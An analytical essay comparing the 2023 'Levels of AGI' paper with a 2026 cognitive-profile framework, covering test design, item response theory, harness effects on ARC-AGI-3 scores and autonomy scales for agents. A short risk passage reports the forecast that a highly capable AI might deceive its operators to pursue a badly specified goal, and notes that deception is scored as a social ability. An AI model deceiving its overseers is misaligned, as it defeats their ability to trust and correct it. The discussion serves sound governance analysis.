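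Kearns's own results suggest that size isn't the whole explanation. When Kearns accounted for size and transformed the scores to allow for their minimum and maximum, two large factors replaced the dominant one, explaining 41% and 36% of the shared variation. Transforming the scores without accounting for size produced almost the same split, 41% and 37%, so the transformation seems to have caused most of the change.

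Haznitrama and colleagues also checked whether their three psychological tests were related to benchmarks that should require the same abilities. Scores on the picture version of Raven's matrices correlated strongly with ARC-AGI-2, another test of visual patterns (0.87), and hardly at all with general benchmark performance (0.09). This pattern is expected if the matrices measure a distinct ability, although the comparison with ARC-AGI-2 covered only six models. Scores on the card-sorting test of cognitive flexibility correlated only weakly with a task-switching benchmark (0.24), and a correlation that small across ten models could easily be chance.

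*CogBattery* tests human groupings most directly. Hou and colleagues sorted their 13 tasks into working memory, cognitive control, episodic memory, social reasoning and metacognition, based on the research each task came from. They set aside one family of models at a time and predicted its score on each task from its general standing on the other tasks. Then they added its scores on tasks from the same group. If the groups reflect real abilities in the models, these scores should improve the predictions.

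The psychological grouping reduced the average error by only 3%, with an uncertainty range from 6% worse to 6% better. Hou and colleagues also tried all 600,600 ways of dividing the tasks into groups of the same sizes, and about 15% of these did at least as well as the psychological grouping. To check that their method could detect real groups, they simulated scores with groupings about as strong as those in a sample of 345 people. In 97 of 100 simulations, no more than 5% of random groupings did as well as the true one.

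This is the best evidence so far that human categories may fit language models poorly, but it has limits. Hou and colleagues tested no closed models, so the results are weak evidence about the most capable systems of late 2026. Their five groups cover only part of the 2026 taxonomy, and they caution that the result doesn't show that models lack the abilities. In the human sample, tasks from the same group were more closely related than tasks from different groups. This wasn't true of the models, but the difference between people and models was small enough to be due to chance.

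For now, testers have no good reason to treat the ten faculty scores as measurements of ten separate abilities in a machine, but they can still use the scores to summarize how it did on ten sets of tasks.

### What the framework's authors say

Burnell and colleagues anticipated much of this criticism. They call their list a starting point and write that AI systems seem certain to develop abilities that don't fit neatly into it. They expect later versions to include these abilities.

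According to the 2026 framework, there are good theoretical reasons to expect each faculty to matter in practice. For example, a system that cannot plan would probably struggle with long, multi-step tasks, and one with poor social understanding would probably do badly in complex dealings with people. But the paper says researchers still need to demonstrate these links.

That is a reasonable defence of a first taxonomy, but it means that what a profile implies in practice is still a hypothesis. Researchers could test it much as Hou and colleagues tested their groups, by giving many systems the planning tests and a set of long projects, then checking whether planning scores predict success on the projects better than overall averages do. If they do, planning is a useful category for machines even if machines plan in a way that no person does.

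## Testing: from a benchmark left unbuilt to a protocol

Finding out what a profile predicts would require an agreed set of tests, which neither paper contains. Morris and colleagues thought building a benchmark was too complex to do alone and only described what a good one would look like. Burnell and colleagues explain how to choose tasks, whom to compare a system with and how to report the result.

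### What the 2023 authors asked for

Some of the AGI definitions that Morris and colleagues reviewed came with tests. Gary Marcus, for example, proposed five tasks: understanding a film, understanding a novel, cooking in any kitchen, writing a bug-free program of 10,000 lines, and translating mathematical proofs from ordinary language into symbols. Morris and colleagues liked having tests attached to a definition and accepted that failing some of these might show that a system isn't an AGI, but they weren't sure that passing all five would show that it is one.

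Mustafa Suleyman's test gives an AI $100,000 and several months to turn it into $1 million. *Levels of AGI* praises the test for focusing on a complex, multi-step task that people value. But it also calls the test narrow and warns that a system aiming only for profit might behave in ways nobody intended.

The "living" benchmark that Morris and colleagues described would need an agreed procedure for adding tasks, and it could borrow from existing collections of language-model tests, such as HELM and BIG-bench. It would also include open-ended and interactive tasks whose quality people have to judge, such as helping a couple plan a wedding while they keep changing their minds. Such a task has no answer key, and two judges might disagree about the result. Morris and colleagues accepted this difficulty because they suspected that these tasks would have better ecological validity (closeness to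 real life) than traditional AI tests or adapted human intelligence tests.

Levels of AGI also suggested that developers show a model's mix of performance levels in the documentation they publish with it, so that users and policymakers would expect uneven results. This was an early, informal version of the 2026 framework's cognitive profile.

A living benchmark makes scores hard to compare over time. If testers add harder tasks during the year, a system that scores 80% in December may be better than one that scored 85% in January. Testers also have to collect human scores for every new task, since most of the 2023 levels are defined by percentiles of skilled adults.

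### The three stages of the 2026 protocol

In the first stage, testers give the system a broad set of tasks covering all ten faculties. Each task should target one ability, so that a low score points to a particular weakness. A test of attention, for instance, might hide one relevant sentence among fifty distracting ones. If the words are simple and the question is easy, a wrong answer probably comes from distraction rather than poor reading or reasoning.

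The tasks should also be held out, meaning that testers keep them private so that they stay out of every system's training data. An independent third party should audit both the tasks and the results. The secrecy makes the audit more important, because other researchers can't check for mistakes in questions they can't see.

Keeping test questions secret is difficult when the model is also private, because testers normally have to send their questions to computers that the developer controls. In August, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a "double-blind" evaluation that may solve this by keeping outside testers' questions in a cryptographic "box", so that nobody can use them to prepare later models. The company is trying it on a Gemini Flash Lite model with partners including the Singapore AI Safety Institute and MLCommons.

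Burnell and colleagues also want tasks to vary in difficulty and format. A planning test in *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026) shows why difficulty matters. Models assign employees to shifts, and each schedule is scored from 0 to 100 against the best possible one, which ordinary optimisation software finds. The problems range from 105 slots to 3,360.

| Model | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
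| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0 | 98.9 | 53.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.7 | 85.4 | 31.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 99.9 | 73.9 | 39.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.1 | 53.6 | 47.6 |

On medium problems, GPT-5.4 is 32 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, but on large ones it is 16 points behind. The first three models score nearly the same on small problems. A tester who used only one size could misjudge which model plans better.

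In the second stage, a large, representative sample of adults does the same tasks. People and systems should get the same instructions, answer format and tools, and the same worked examples if there are any.

Testing people is expensive. When ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public on its puzzle games, it paid them $115 for each 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game they completed. At that rate, testing 1,000 people for one session on each of the ten faculties would cost $1.15 million before bonuses, and replacing the tasks would mean paying for new tests.

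In the third stage, testers calculate an overall score for every person and system in each faculty, then the percentage of people each system beats. They should also report how uncertain each estimate is. Besides doubts about whether the tasks measure the right faculty, Burnell and colleagues name the quality of the tasks and the randomness of the systems as the two main sources of uncertainty.

Randomness matters most in long tasks. A system that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete a 20-step task on only 36% of attempts, so a tester learns very little from a single attempt. Testers may need a very large number of repetitions. Kang and Aaron (2026), in *Agentic Evaluations at Scale*, report that Kaggle, where they both work, needed about 400,000 hands of poker to find statistically significant differences between models.

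The quality of a task depends partly on how its prompt is worded. While building games for DeepMind's test-design contest, the blogger zxsimon worried that models might not be using their full ability, or might do better with a different framing of the question. zxsimon suggests trying many prompts and reporting the range of results. That would fit the protocol, though it would again multiply the amount of testing.

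### Scoring with item response theory

Burnell and colleagues suggest item response theory for turning the results in a faculty into one score, but they don't describe it. It places the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker on one scale. In the simplest version, a test-taker with ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

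The chance is 50% when ability equals difficulty, 73% when ability is one unit higher, and 27% when it is one unit lower.

Suppose a system answers three questions with difficulties −1, 0 and 1, and gets the first two right. The best estimate of its ability is the value of θ at which we would expect two right answers, which is about 0.8. At that value its chances on the three questions are 86%, 69% and 45%, which add up to 2. Another system gets two out of three right on questions with difficulties 1, 2 and 3. Its raw score is the same, but its estimated ability is 2.8.

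Three questions give only a rough estimate of ability. The standard error of θ is 1 divided by the square root of the sum of P(1 − P) over all the questions, which is about 1.3 for the first system. If people's abilities follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, an ability of 0.8 is at the 79th percentile, but one standard error in either direction covers the 31st percentile to the 98th. With 100 questions at each difficulty and 200 right answers, the standard error falls to 0.13 and the range narrows to roughly the 75th to the 82nd percentile.

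Because difficulty and ability are on one scale, testers can compare two systems that answered different questions. That would help with the living benchmark proposed in 2023. As long as its old and new versions share enough questions, testers can place the new questions on the old scale and compare systems that took different versions. Fuller forms of the theory also estimate how sharply each question separates strong test-takers from weak ones, and give more weight to questions that do this well.

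The model assumes that a question is equally hard for any two test-takers of the same ability, but this can fail when people and machines take the same test. In the digit tasks that Hou and colleagues used, the task that was harder for people was easier for language models. Testers would have to find such questions and either remove them or model them separately. Otherwise, the formula would produce percentiles that look precise but mean little.

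### Lifelike tasks or isolated abilities

Morris and colleagues wanted tests that resemble real work, which almost always uses several abilities together. Burnell and colleagues instead want each test to isolate one ability, which usually means removing most of what makes work realistic.

Kang and Aaron describe a test that would have suited "Levels of AGI" (2023). A wastewater engineer in Turkey with 20 years of experience knew of fatal incidents in which people had failed to follow safety protocols. He used his professional knowledge to build a benchmark that tests whether AI could help him prevent more of them. The subject is important, and he was in a good position to decide which mistakes matter.

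Suppose a model fails by telling a worker to enter a tank before checking the air. It may not have known the rule, or it may have overlooked a gas reading or put the steps in the wrong order. From the failure alone, the developer can't tell which of these to fix or reliably predict how the model would do in a hospital. Separate tests of knowledge, attention and planning could help with both, though a model might pass all three and still give the dangerous advice because it couldn't combine those abilities.

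The shift-scheduling test falls somewhere between the two. Employers need schedules, and the author says the test isolates planning from general reasoning. It can be scored cleanly because it leaves out much of the real job, such as persuading someone to cover a Sunday shift. It also may not isolate planning completely. Filling 3,360 slots requires keeping track of a lot of information and writing a very long answer without mistakes, so a low score on the large problems could come from weak attention or working memory.

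Burnell and colleagues answer the concern about realism by saying that cognitive tests are no substitute for trying a system on the work it will actually do, and they call such trials "absolutely critical" before deployment. They see the two kinds of test as complementary. Cognitive tests can explain why a model fails and help developers improve it, while trials on actual work can show whether to use a system for a particular job and help predict its economic effects.

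This is a good answer for anyone deciding whether to use a system, since a hospital that followed it would not choose a program for its reasoning percentile. It is a weaker answer to Morris and colleagues, who wanted lifelike tasks in the AGI benchmark itself. The 2026 framework bases its comparison with general human intelligence on the cognitive tests and excludes the deployment tests from the profile. It also has no rule for when the two kinds of test conflict. If a system scored above the median in all ten faculties but kept failing at ordinary office jobs, Burnell and colleagues would presumably want to revise the tests or the taxonomy, but they don't say how many failures would justify that.

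Testers could close part of the gap within the framework. It includes two composite faculties, problem solving and social cognition, to test how well a system combines its abilities. Testers could use tasks like the engineer's for these two and keep the isolated tests for the other eight.

The blogger zxsimon also points out that researchers have decades of results linking people's cognitive test scores to success at work, but very little such evidence for language models. zxsimon thinks a good test should either closely match the real task or give stable results when the prompts and context change, and admits that their team's prize-winning entry does neither.

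### Which system takes the test

A modern AI product contains a language model and other parts, such as developer instructions, a search engine, a place to run code or a way of calling other models. Morris and colleagues left open whether tests should allow tools, saying that the answer might depend on the task. Burnell and colleagues recommend, as a general rule, testing the whole AI system, including everything built into it.

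Their reasons are mostly practical. Companies often don't disclose how their systems work, and the parts may be impossible to separate. A bare model's score would also be a poor guide to the product people use. They add that human brains have specialised parts too, and nobody tests those separately to measure a person's intelligence.

They admit that this approach has awkward results. The same model can seem more intelligent because someone has built better software around it, which is like concluding that a calculator makes a person more intelligent. Tools can also change what a test measures, as when internet access turns a memory test into a search test. Burnell and colleagues say that human participants should at least have the same tools as the AI. This makes the comparison fair, but the test still doesn't measure memory if everyone can search the internet.

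A model's test score can depend heavily on the harness, the software that shows the model the task and carries out its moves. ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to work out both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness and 99.9% with another one, the Provider Adapter.

With the standard harness, Astra can carry forward only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter also preserves Astra's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories instead of losing them. ARC Prize tested Astra with both at six levels of reasoning effort, and the two headline figures come from different levels.

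| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At equal effort, the difference is 36 points at the maximum setting and 45 at high. With the adapter, effort hardly affects the score. The high-effort run also cost less with the adapter, about $19,000 compared with $41,000 for the standard harness. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 99.9%, while the AGI Society quotes both.

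OpenAI had raised the issue before Astra came out. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders report that the official harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the record once it passed 175,000 characters. The earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out each game repeatedly. When they kept the reasoning and summarised old material, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra support the finding.

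These percentages measure how efficiently a player uses actions compared with a human baseline, not the share of games won. Bigio and Sanders estimate that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. A score of 62.7% may therefore already be better than a typical person's, though ARC Prize measured it on a different set of games.

Burnell and colleagues' rule supports using the higher score, because OpenAI uses the same two settings in ChatGPT and in its coding tool, Codex. Common sense about the comparison with humans also supports it, since people remember between moves what they were trying to do. A player who forgot everything except a few written notes would do badly at these games without being bad at learning. But ARC Prize's human testers had no scratch pad, while Astra had one even with the standard harness, so neither arrangement puts Astra and the testers in exactly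 the same conditions.

ARC Prize defends the standard harness because it lets different companies' models be compared through the same interface, and because it believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The first reason is strong. If every company brings its own harness, a difference in scores may come from the harness. Kang and Aaron describe a dispute like this, in which a laboratory reran a Kaggle benchmark with its own method of condensing history and published much better results. ARC Prize now reports both scores, which is useful for a cognitive profile because the difference roughly shows how much Astra depends on having its reasoning preserved.

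ARC Prize found that Astra, run through the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among people who completed it, so it is somewhat stricter than a median of everyone who tried.

ARC Prize also tried a third harness, PRO-LONG, in which Astra could write and run its own code. In a maze game with guards, it wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict where patrols would go. The human testers had no similar tool. Under the 2026 protocol, these results couldn't count towards a percentile unless people got a code interpreter too, and then the test would partly measure programming skill.

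Astra's scores also support the 2023 argument for a living benchmark. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, and then Astra reached 62.7% even without the adapter. ARC Prize is already considering what its next benchmark should test, including open-ended innovation. It says the games in ARC-AGI-3 have fixed rules and definite goals, so they don't represent the complexity of the real world.

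### What people have built since March 2026

When DeepMind published the cognitive framework, it started a contest with Kaggle to produce some of the missing tests. Burnell and Kelly invited entries on learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition from 17 March to 16 April 2026. The $200,000 in prize money was split into $10,000 for each of the top two entries in every category and $25,000 for each of the four best overall. They promised to announce the results on 1 June.

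zxsimon's winning entry in the executive-functions category, Turn Bench, is a set of simple strategy games. The blogger wanted games that anyone could learn quickly, with one clearly best strategy, so that a mistake would reveal something about planning or flexibility and not about skill at a complicated game. Half of the games involve gathering resources or building a farm. The others are battles between two teams of three creatures, in which the player has to discover which creature beats which. In some battles the answer reverses partway through.

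One model, Qwen3-30B, found a winning match on its third turn. It then tried its other creatures to confirm that they were worse, and the rules had reversed by the time it settled on a plan, around turn 13. It didn't explore again and kept making bad trades. zxsimon reads this as weak working memory combined with poor flexibility. Five people tried the battles and found them trivial. That suggests the games are fair, but five people are too few for a human baseline. Even if all five won every battle, the true success rate among people could plausibly be as low as 55%.

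The shift-scheduling test was another entry in the same category. Others have put similar work on Kaggle, though not necessarily for the contest. In *The Metacognitive Probe*, Oliveira (2026) gives five ways to check whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, and warns in the subtitle that the result is "not a validated metacognition scale".

Reports of the other winners are less reliable. An opinion piece, nocode.tech's *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*, says that the results came out on 1 June and that Eros GenAI won one of the four large prizes with GAUGE, a test of whether models recognise their own uncertainty. It also repeats online complaints that another winning entry was obviously AI-generated and suggests that the judges couldn't tell, but it gives no evidence of how they reached their decisions. While the contest was running, Kang and Aaron said that judging originality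 still takes human experts and that getting those experts to agree also takes work.

Whether or not the complaint is true, a prize is not the independent audit that Burnell and colleagues ask for. A public contest is also hard to reconcile with their demand for secret questions, since Kang and Aaron describe open-source results as part of the purpose. Tests that generate new problems can partly solve this. Anyone can read how the shift-scheduling test works, but a tester can still produce schedules that no model has seen. A developer could, however, train a model on thousands of similar ones.

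Burnell and colleagues said in March that they were working with academic researchers on robust, held-out tests. By early December 2026, no full cognitive profile of a real system had turned up, nor had the scores from a representative sample of adults that such a profile would need. Either may exist unpublished or in a little-known place. The contest could not have produced a full profile on its own because it covered only five of the ten faculties. ARC Prize has the larger human sample, but only for one kind of game.

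## Autonomy and risk: what the newer framework leaves out

A hospital or an employer couldn't determine from even a complete cognitive profile how much to let a system do without supervision. In 2023, Morris and colleagues addressed that question with a separate scale, the six autonomy levels.

### The six autonomy levels

| Autonomy level | How they share the work | Example | Capability said to unlock it | Risks |
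|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | The person does everything | Sketching with a pencil | None | Only those that already exist |
| 1: AI as a Tool | The person controls the task and automates routine parts | Reading a sign with a translation app | Possible: Emerging narrow AI. Likely: Competent narrow AI | Loss of skills, disruption of established industries |
| 2: AI as a Consultant | The AI does substantial work, but only when asked | Having a language model summarise documents | Possible: Competent narrow AI. Likely: Expert narrow AI or Emerging AGI | Over-trust, radicalization, targeted manipulation |
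| 3: AI as a Collaborator | The two are equals and coordinate goals and tasks | Training at chess with a chess program | Possible: Emerging AGI. Likely: Expert narrow AI or Competent AGI | Treating AI as human, rapid social change |
| 4: AI as an Expert | The AI leads, and the person guides it or does sub-tasks | Using AI to advance science, as with protein folding | Possible: Virtuoso narrow AI. Likely: Expert AGI | Widespread ennui, mass job losses, decline of human exceptionalism |
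| 5: AI as an Agent | The AI is fully autonomous | An autonomous personal assistant | Likely: Virtuoso AGI or superintelligence | Misalignment, concentration of power |

A capability level "unlocks" a role if people could, or probably would, successfully deploy and adopt AI at that level in the role. General systems tend to unlock roles at lower performance levels than narrow ones. A narrow system probably has to be Expert to serve as a Consultant, but a general one only has to be Emerging, because it may be Competent or even Expert at some tasks.

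The word "Expert" appears on both 2023 scales, but "AI as an Expert" describes who leads the work, not how well the system performs.

### Why autonomy is separate from capability

Morris and colleagues argue that better capabilities make new roles available to a system, but people still choose which role it gets. Designers and users may have good reasons to choose less autonomy than the system's capabilities allow. Even when fully self-driving cars are common, people may still want ordinary ones for teaching learners, driving tests, the pleasure of driving, or weather in which the sensors don't work. Similarly, a company could build an AGI and decide not to let it act autonomously, or allow it more freedom in some settings than in others.

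Keeping the scales separate also helps people assess risk, which depends on the task, the interface and the user as well as on the model. A model that suggests a drug dose to a doctor is less dangerous than the same model connected directly to the drip. If autonomy were part of the capability score, the two systems would seem to differ in ability, when they differ only in what people allow them to do.

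The separation isn't complete, because some abilities matter more than others for working independently. The Collaborator, Expert and Agent roles may work well only if the system knows when to ask for help, understands what people are thinking and has social and emotional skills.

### Risks at each performance level

The 2023 paper also links risks to performance. Below Expert AGI, most risks come from people misusing AI, by accident or on purpose. Emerging and Competent systems also get tasks wrong. An Expert AGI would probably make fewer mistakes, but it could replace workers in more and more industries.

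Morris and colleagues expect the most extreme risks at the Virtuoso AGI and superintelligence levels. A system that outperforms its operators at a wide range of tasks might deceive them to achieve a goal they had specified badly. If systems move up the levels faster than regulators and diplomats can respond, the first country to build a superintelligence might gain a large military advantage.

The order in which a system acquires skills could also be dangerous, for example if it became very good at chemical engineering before becoming good at ethical reasoning. An overall level would not show that combination. A cognitive profile might not show it either, because specialist knowledge is only one part of the memory score and the 2026 taxonomy has no entry for ethical reasoning.

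These forecasts are based on argument rather than measurement, and "Levels of AGI" calls for a more complete analysis of the risks at each level. Still, the forecasts give regulators a list of problems to prepare for before a system reaches the next level.

### What the 2026 framework has instead

Burnell and colleagues include no autonomy scale or table of risks. They come closest to listing dangerous abilities under social cognition, where they include deception and persuasion and note that each could be considered harmful depending on the context.

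This is consistent with the earlier paper. Morris and colleagues leaned towards testing dangerous capabilities, because most of them also have good uses, but worried that malicious developers could use a public benchmark to strengthen those capabilities. The 2026 protocol's secret test questions would reduce that danger, although Burnell and colleagues recommend them for a different reason.

Because the profile includes deception under social cognition, a system that is better at misleading people would get a higher score, and readers might take that as good news. Testers would also have to decide how to score a system that refuses to deceive anyone. If they mark the refusal as a failure, they record an unwillingness to lie as a lack of social ability.

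Response speed matters for safety too. Burnell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which has to spot hazards correctly and in time. They don't discuss how speed affects supervision, but a person has little chance to stop a bad action when a system takes a hundred actions a minute.

Instead of discussing risk, Burnell and colleagues mainly offer a paragraph on propensities, meaning what a system tends to do rather than what it can do. Examples are how willing it is to take risks and how well it is aligned with human values. They say these tendencies will strongly affect a system's safety and reliability, and that studying them will be critical for deployment decisions and governance. But they put a full account "beyond the scope of this paper".

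### How to measure a tendency

The 2026 framework cites a paper that shows why propensities need different mathematics from capabilities. More of a capability normally helps, but too much or too little of a propensity can cause failure. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a choice between a guaranteed $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5, so the middle option is best. An overcautious system takes the $10, and a reckless one gambles on the $500.

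They adapt item response theory by multiplying its usual rising curve by a falling one, so that the chance of success is high only within an ideal band. If θ is the system's risk aversion and the band runs from l to u, the chance of success is

P = A × 1 / (1 + e^−a(θ − l)) × 1 / (1 + e^−a(u − θ))

The value a sets how steeply the curve falls at the edges, and A scales it to peak at 100%. In the example, the band runs from −3 to 1 and a is 1.65. A system in the middle of the band, at −1, is certain to choose well. The chance of choosing well is about 54% at the upper edge and 4% for a very cautious system at 3. If u is infinitely high, so that a system can never have too much of the quality, the formula becomes the ordinary one for ability.

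Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested 12 language models on four propensities: preferring red to blue, avoiding risk, seeking company, and answering questions beyond one's knowledge. They instructed each model to lean one way or the other, and in most cases its measured propensity closely followed the instructions. A propensity can therefore depend on the instructions a company gives its model, which supports Burnell and colleagues' advice to test whole systems.

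The researchers also checked whether propensities help predict which questions a model will get right. They measured how often a predictor rated a question the model got right above one it got wrong; guessing would score 50%. Adding propensities to 18 measures of the abilities each question demands raised this score by 1.9 percentage points on benchmarks the predictor hadn't seen. On new questions from benchmarks it had seen, the gain was only 0.15 points, which could be chance.

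These are small gains, and none of the four tendencies is as worrying as a readiness to deceive. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues expect propensities to matter more in long tasks where a system acts independently, but leave that for later work. A follow-up, *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026), proposes a general set of propensities for comparing systems across many situations. It also notes that the EU's code of practice for AI suggests considering propensities.

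Unlike the cognitive profile, a propensity profile would have to show the range that suits a particular job. A system at the 90th percentile for reasoning is better than one at the 50th, but one at the 90th percentile for risk-taking may be worse.

### A narrower aim or a loss for policymakers

Burnell and colleagues don't explain why they left out autonomy levels and a list of risks, so any account of their reasons is an interpretation.

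DeepMind's researchers may have deliberately limited the framework to measurement. Autonomy depends largely on how people deploy a system, and a cognitive profile would be less useful if it changed whenever a company added an approval step. They say their taxonomy focuses on cognitive capabilities and that a full understanding of AI behaviour will require much more. Researchers can also still use the 2023 levels. Morris, Burnell and others were still using the performance levels in their report on jaggedness two months before the new framework.

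One could also see the omission as a loss for policymakers. Burnell and colleagues present the framework partly as a way to help them, and warn in the abstract that unclear measures of progress could hinder responsible governance. Yet an official who has a system's cognitive profile can't look up which roles the system is ready for or which risks to expect. The 2023 table doesn't help, because it is organised by named levels and nobody has published a way to convert a profile into a level.

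The omission was probably deliberate, but it is still a drawback, especially for readers who treat the new framework as a replacement for the old one. Readers who use both lose little, and could even improve on the 2023 table. Suppose two systems both qualify as Expert AGI, but the first is at the 95th percentile for metacognition and the second is at the 20th. The table would give them the same rating, but their cognitive profiles would show that the second is much less likely to notice its own mistakes and so needs closer supervision.

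### Later autonomy scales

Other researchers have continued the work on autonomy. The paper closest to a DeepMind successor is *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, by Atoosa Kasirzadeh of Carnegie Mellon University and Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind. It adapts the levels of autonomous driving into a scale from A.0, where a system can act only as its user dictates, to A.5, where it does every task without oversight or control.

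Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate three other properties separately: generality, the complexity of a system's goals, and efficacy, which is its power to change its surroundings. Efficacy reflects a danger that an autonomy level doesn't. An AI that can only recommend trades is much less risky than one that can carry out trades worth millions of dollars, even if both work without supervision. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel conclude that full autonomy isn't a desirable goal unless a system's effects are wholly contained and its capabilities are well aligned and significantly limited.

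In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) separate autonomy from capability more explicitly. They define autonomy as the extent to which developers have designed an agent to work without its user, and name five levels after the user's role. To show that autonomy is a design choice, they take one request, for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, and change only the user's role while keeping the model and tools the same.

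| User's role | What happens |
|---|---|
| Operator | The user plans the research, and the agent helps with searches and summaries |
| Collaborator | They edit a plan together and divide the work |
| Consultant | The agent does most of the work and asks which topics to explore further |
| Approver | The agent asks only for things like passwords and approval of the report's format |
| Observer | The agent writes the whole report, and the user can only watch or switch it off |

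Feng and colleagues object that earlier frameworks, including the Levels scheme, suggest that powerful capabilities lead to effective agents only at the higher autonomy levels. This objection is a little unfair to Morris and colleagues, who also wrote that less autonomy may be preferable even for very capable systems. The two groups actually disagree about minimum capability. The 2023 table sets a minimum for each role, but Feng and colleagues point out that even a weak agent can work autonomously on simple, well-defined tasks.

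They also propose autonomy certificates. A developer would submit an agent to an outside body, which would test it and certify the highest autonomy level at which it may operate. The certificate would apply only to that agent's model, tools and setting, so a significant change would require a new one. Certificates are more practical for a regulator than the 2023 scale, which has no procedure for checking a system's level.

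A certificate could still make an agent seem safer than it is, because an agent that needs approval isn't much safer than a fully autonomous one if its user approves everything without reading it. Feng and colleagues raise this problem themselves. Even so, *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating the risks of AI agents that organisations build for themselves, adopts their five levels and cites the Levels scheme as background.

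### Have personal assistants reached full autonomy?

In 2023 Morris and colleagues marked autonomous personal assistants as "not yet unlocked" and expected them to require Virtuoso AGI or superintelligence. By December 2026 OpenAI was selling personal agents called Dots, and Meta had launched a similar product, Muse. If these products are fully autonomous and run on models below the Virtuoso level, the 2023 prediction was wrong.

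Dots do a lot without being asked. They run on GPT-6 Astra, and each has its own cloud computer and browser. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that they can monitor work across a user's apps, and that OpenAI's examples include updating presentations when plans change and fixing software bugs. In one demonstration, a Dot notices that its user is working through dinner, checks the calendar and suggests two meals.

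But the user then chooses a meal, and the Dot waits for approval before ordering it. Keverenge also reports that Dots use read-only tools when they look for ways to help in the background, that users can block particular actions or require approval for them, and that tasks such as changing a password are always left to the user. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes a Dot that notices a recently bought television is now $300 cheaper but starts a refund request only once the user approves. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that purchases through ChatGPT's Wallet feature also need the user's approval.

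These accounts rely mainly on OpenAI's own descriptions, so they show what the company designed Dots to do but not how reliably Dots do it. Keverenge says only that Meta has similar ambitions for Muse to act across people's apps and services, which isn't enough to give Muse a level.

Whether Dots count as fully autonomous depends partly on the scale, because "full autonomy" has at least three meanings. The placements in this table are approximate.

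| Scale | Highest level | Closest level for Dots |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Acts in an aligned way without continuous oversight, but knows when to consult people | AI as an Expert (4), with some features of an Agent (5) |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Does all tasks without oversight or control | A.3: does most tasks alone but needs input on critical decisions |
| Feng and colleagues | The user can only watch or switch the agent off | Approver (4 of 5), and sometimes Consultant (3) |

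Dots clearly fall short of the highest level on the two later scales. The 2023 scale is harder to apply, because even a fully autonomous agent is supposed to consult people when appropriate. Asking before spending someone's money could be a sign of good judgment, but an agent that asks because a rule forces it to hasn't shown that it knows when to ask. *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes user-defined rules and a separate check before Dots act, so OpenAI doesn't rely on the agent's judgment alone.

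Dots therefore don't refute the 2023 claim. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), published the month Dots launched, also says that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, though it cites a 2025 source for this. But Dots don't confirm the claim either. OpenAI may require approvals because Astra would make too many mistakes without them, or because customers and lawyers would insist on them however good it was. Morris and colleagues themselves argued that designers need not use the highest level available, so a cautious product doesn't show that a more autonomous one would fail.

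Their prediction for the level below looks more doubtful. They expected "AI as an Expert", in which the AI leads and a person guides it, to become likely with Expert AGI. Dots nearly fit this role when they find their own work and do most of it. If Astra is only a Competent AGI, the role has arrived one level early. Morris and colleagues allowed for uneven systems to take on more autonomy in tasks that suit them, which could explain Dots but also makes the prediction very hard to disprove.

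A better test would measure how much help an agent needs, regardless of what its maker allows. Feng and colleagues propose such a test, which they call an "assisted evaluation." The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If its success rate falls short of a chosen target, a user gives approvals in the next round, then advice, and then more direct help until the agent reaches the target. Suppose the target is 95%, and an agent books 80% of trips correctly alone, 90% with approvals and 96% when the user also explains their preferences. This agent would be at the Consultant level, even if its maker sold it as fully autonomous.

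If Dots reached the target alone on a wide range of personal tasks, that would be good evidence that Astra has unlocked full autonomy. To refute the 2023 claim, testers would also have to show that Astra is below Virtuoso AGI. That would require comparisons with skilled adults, which nobody has yet published.
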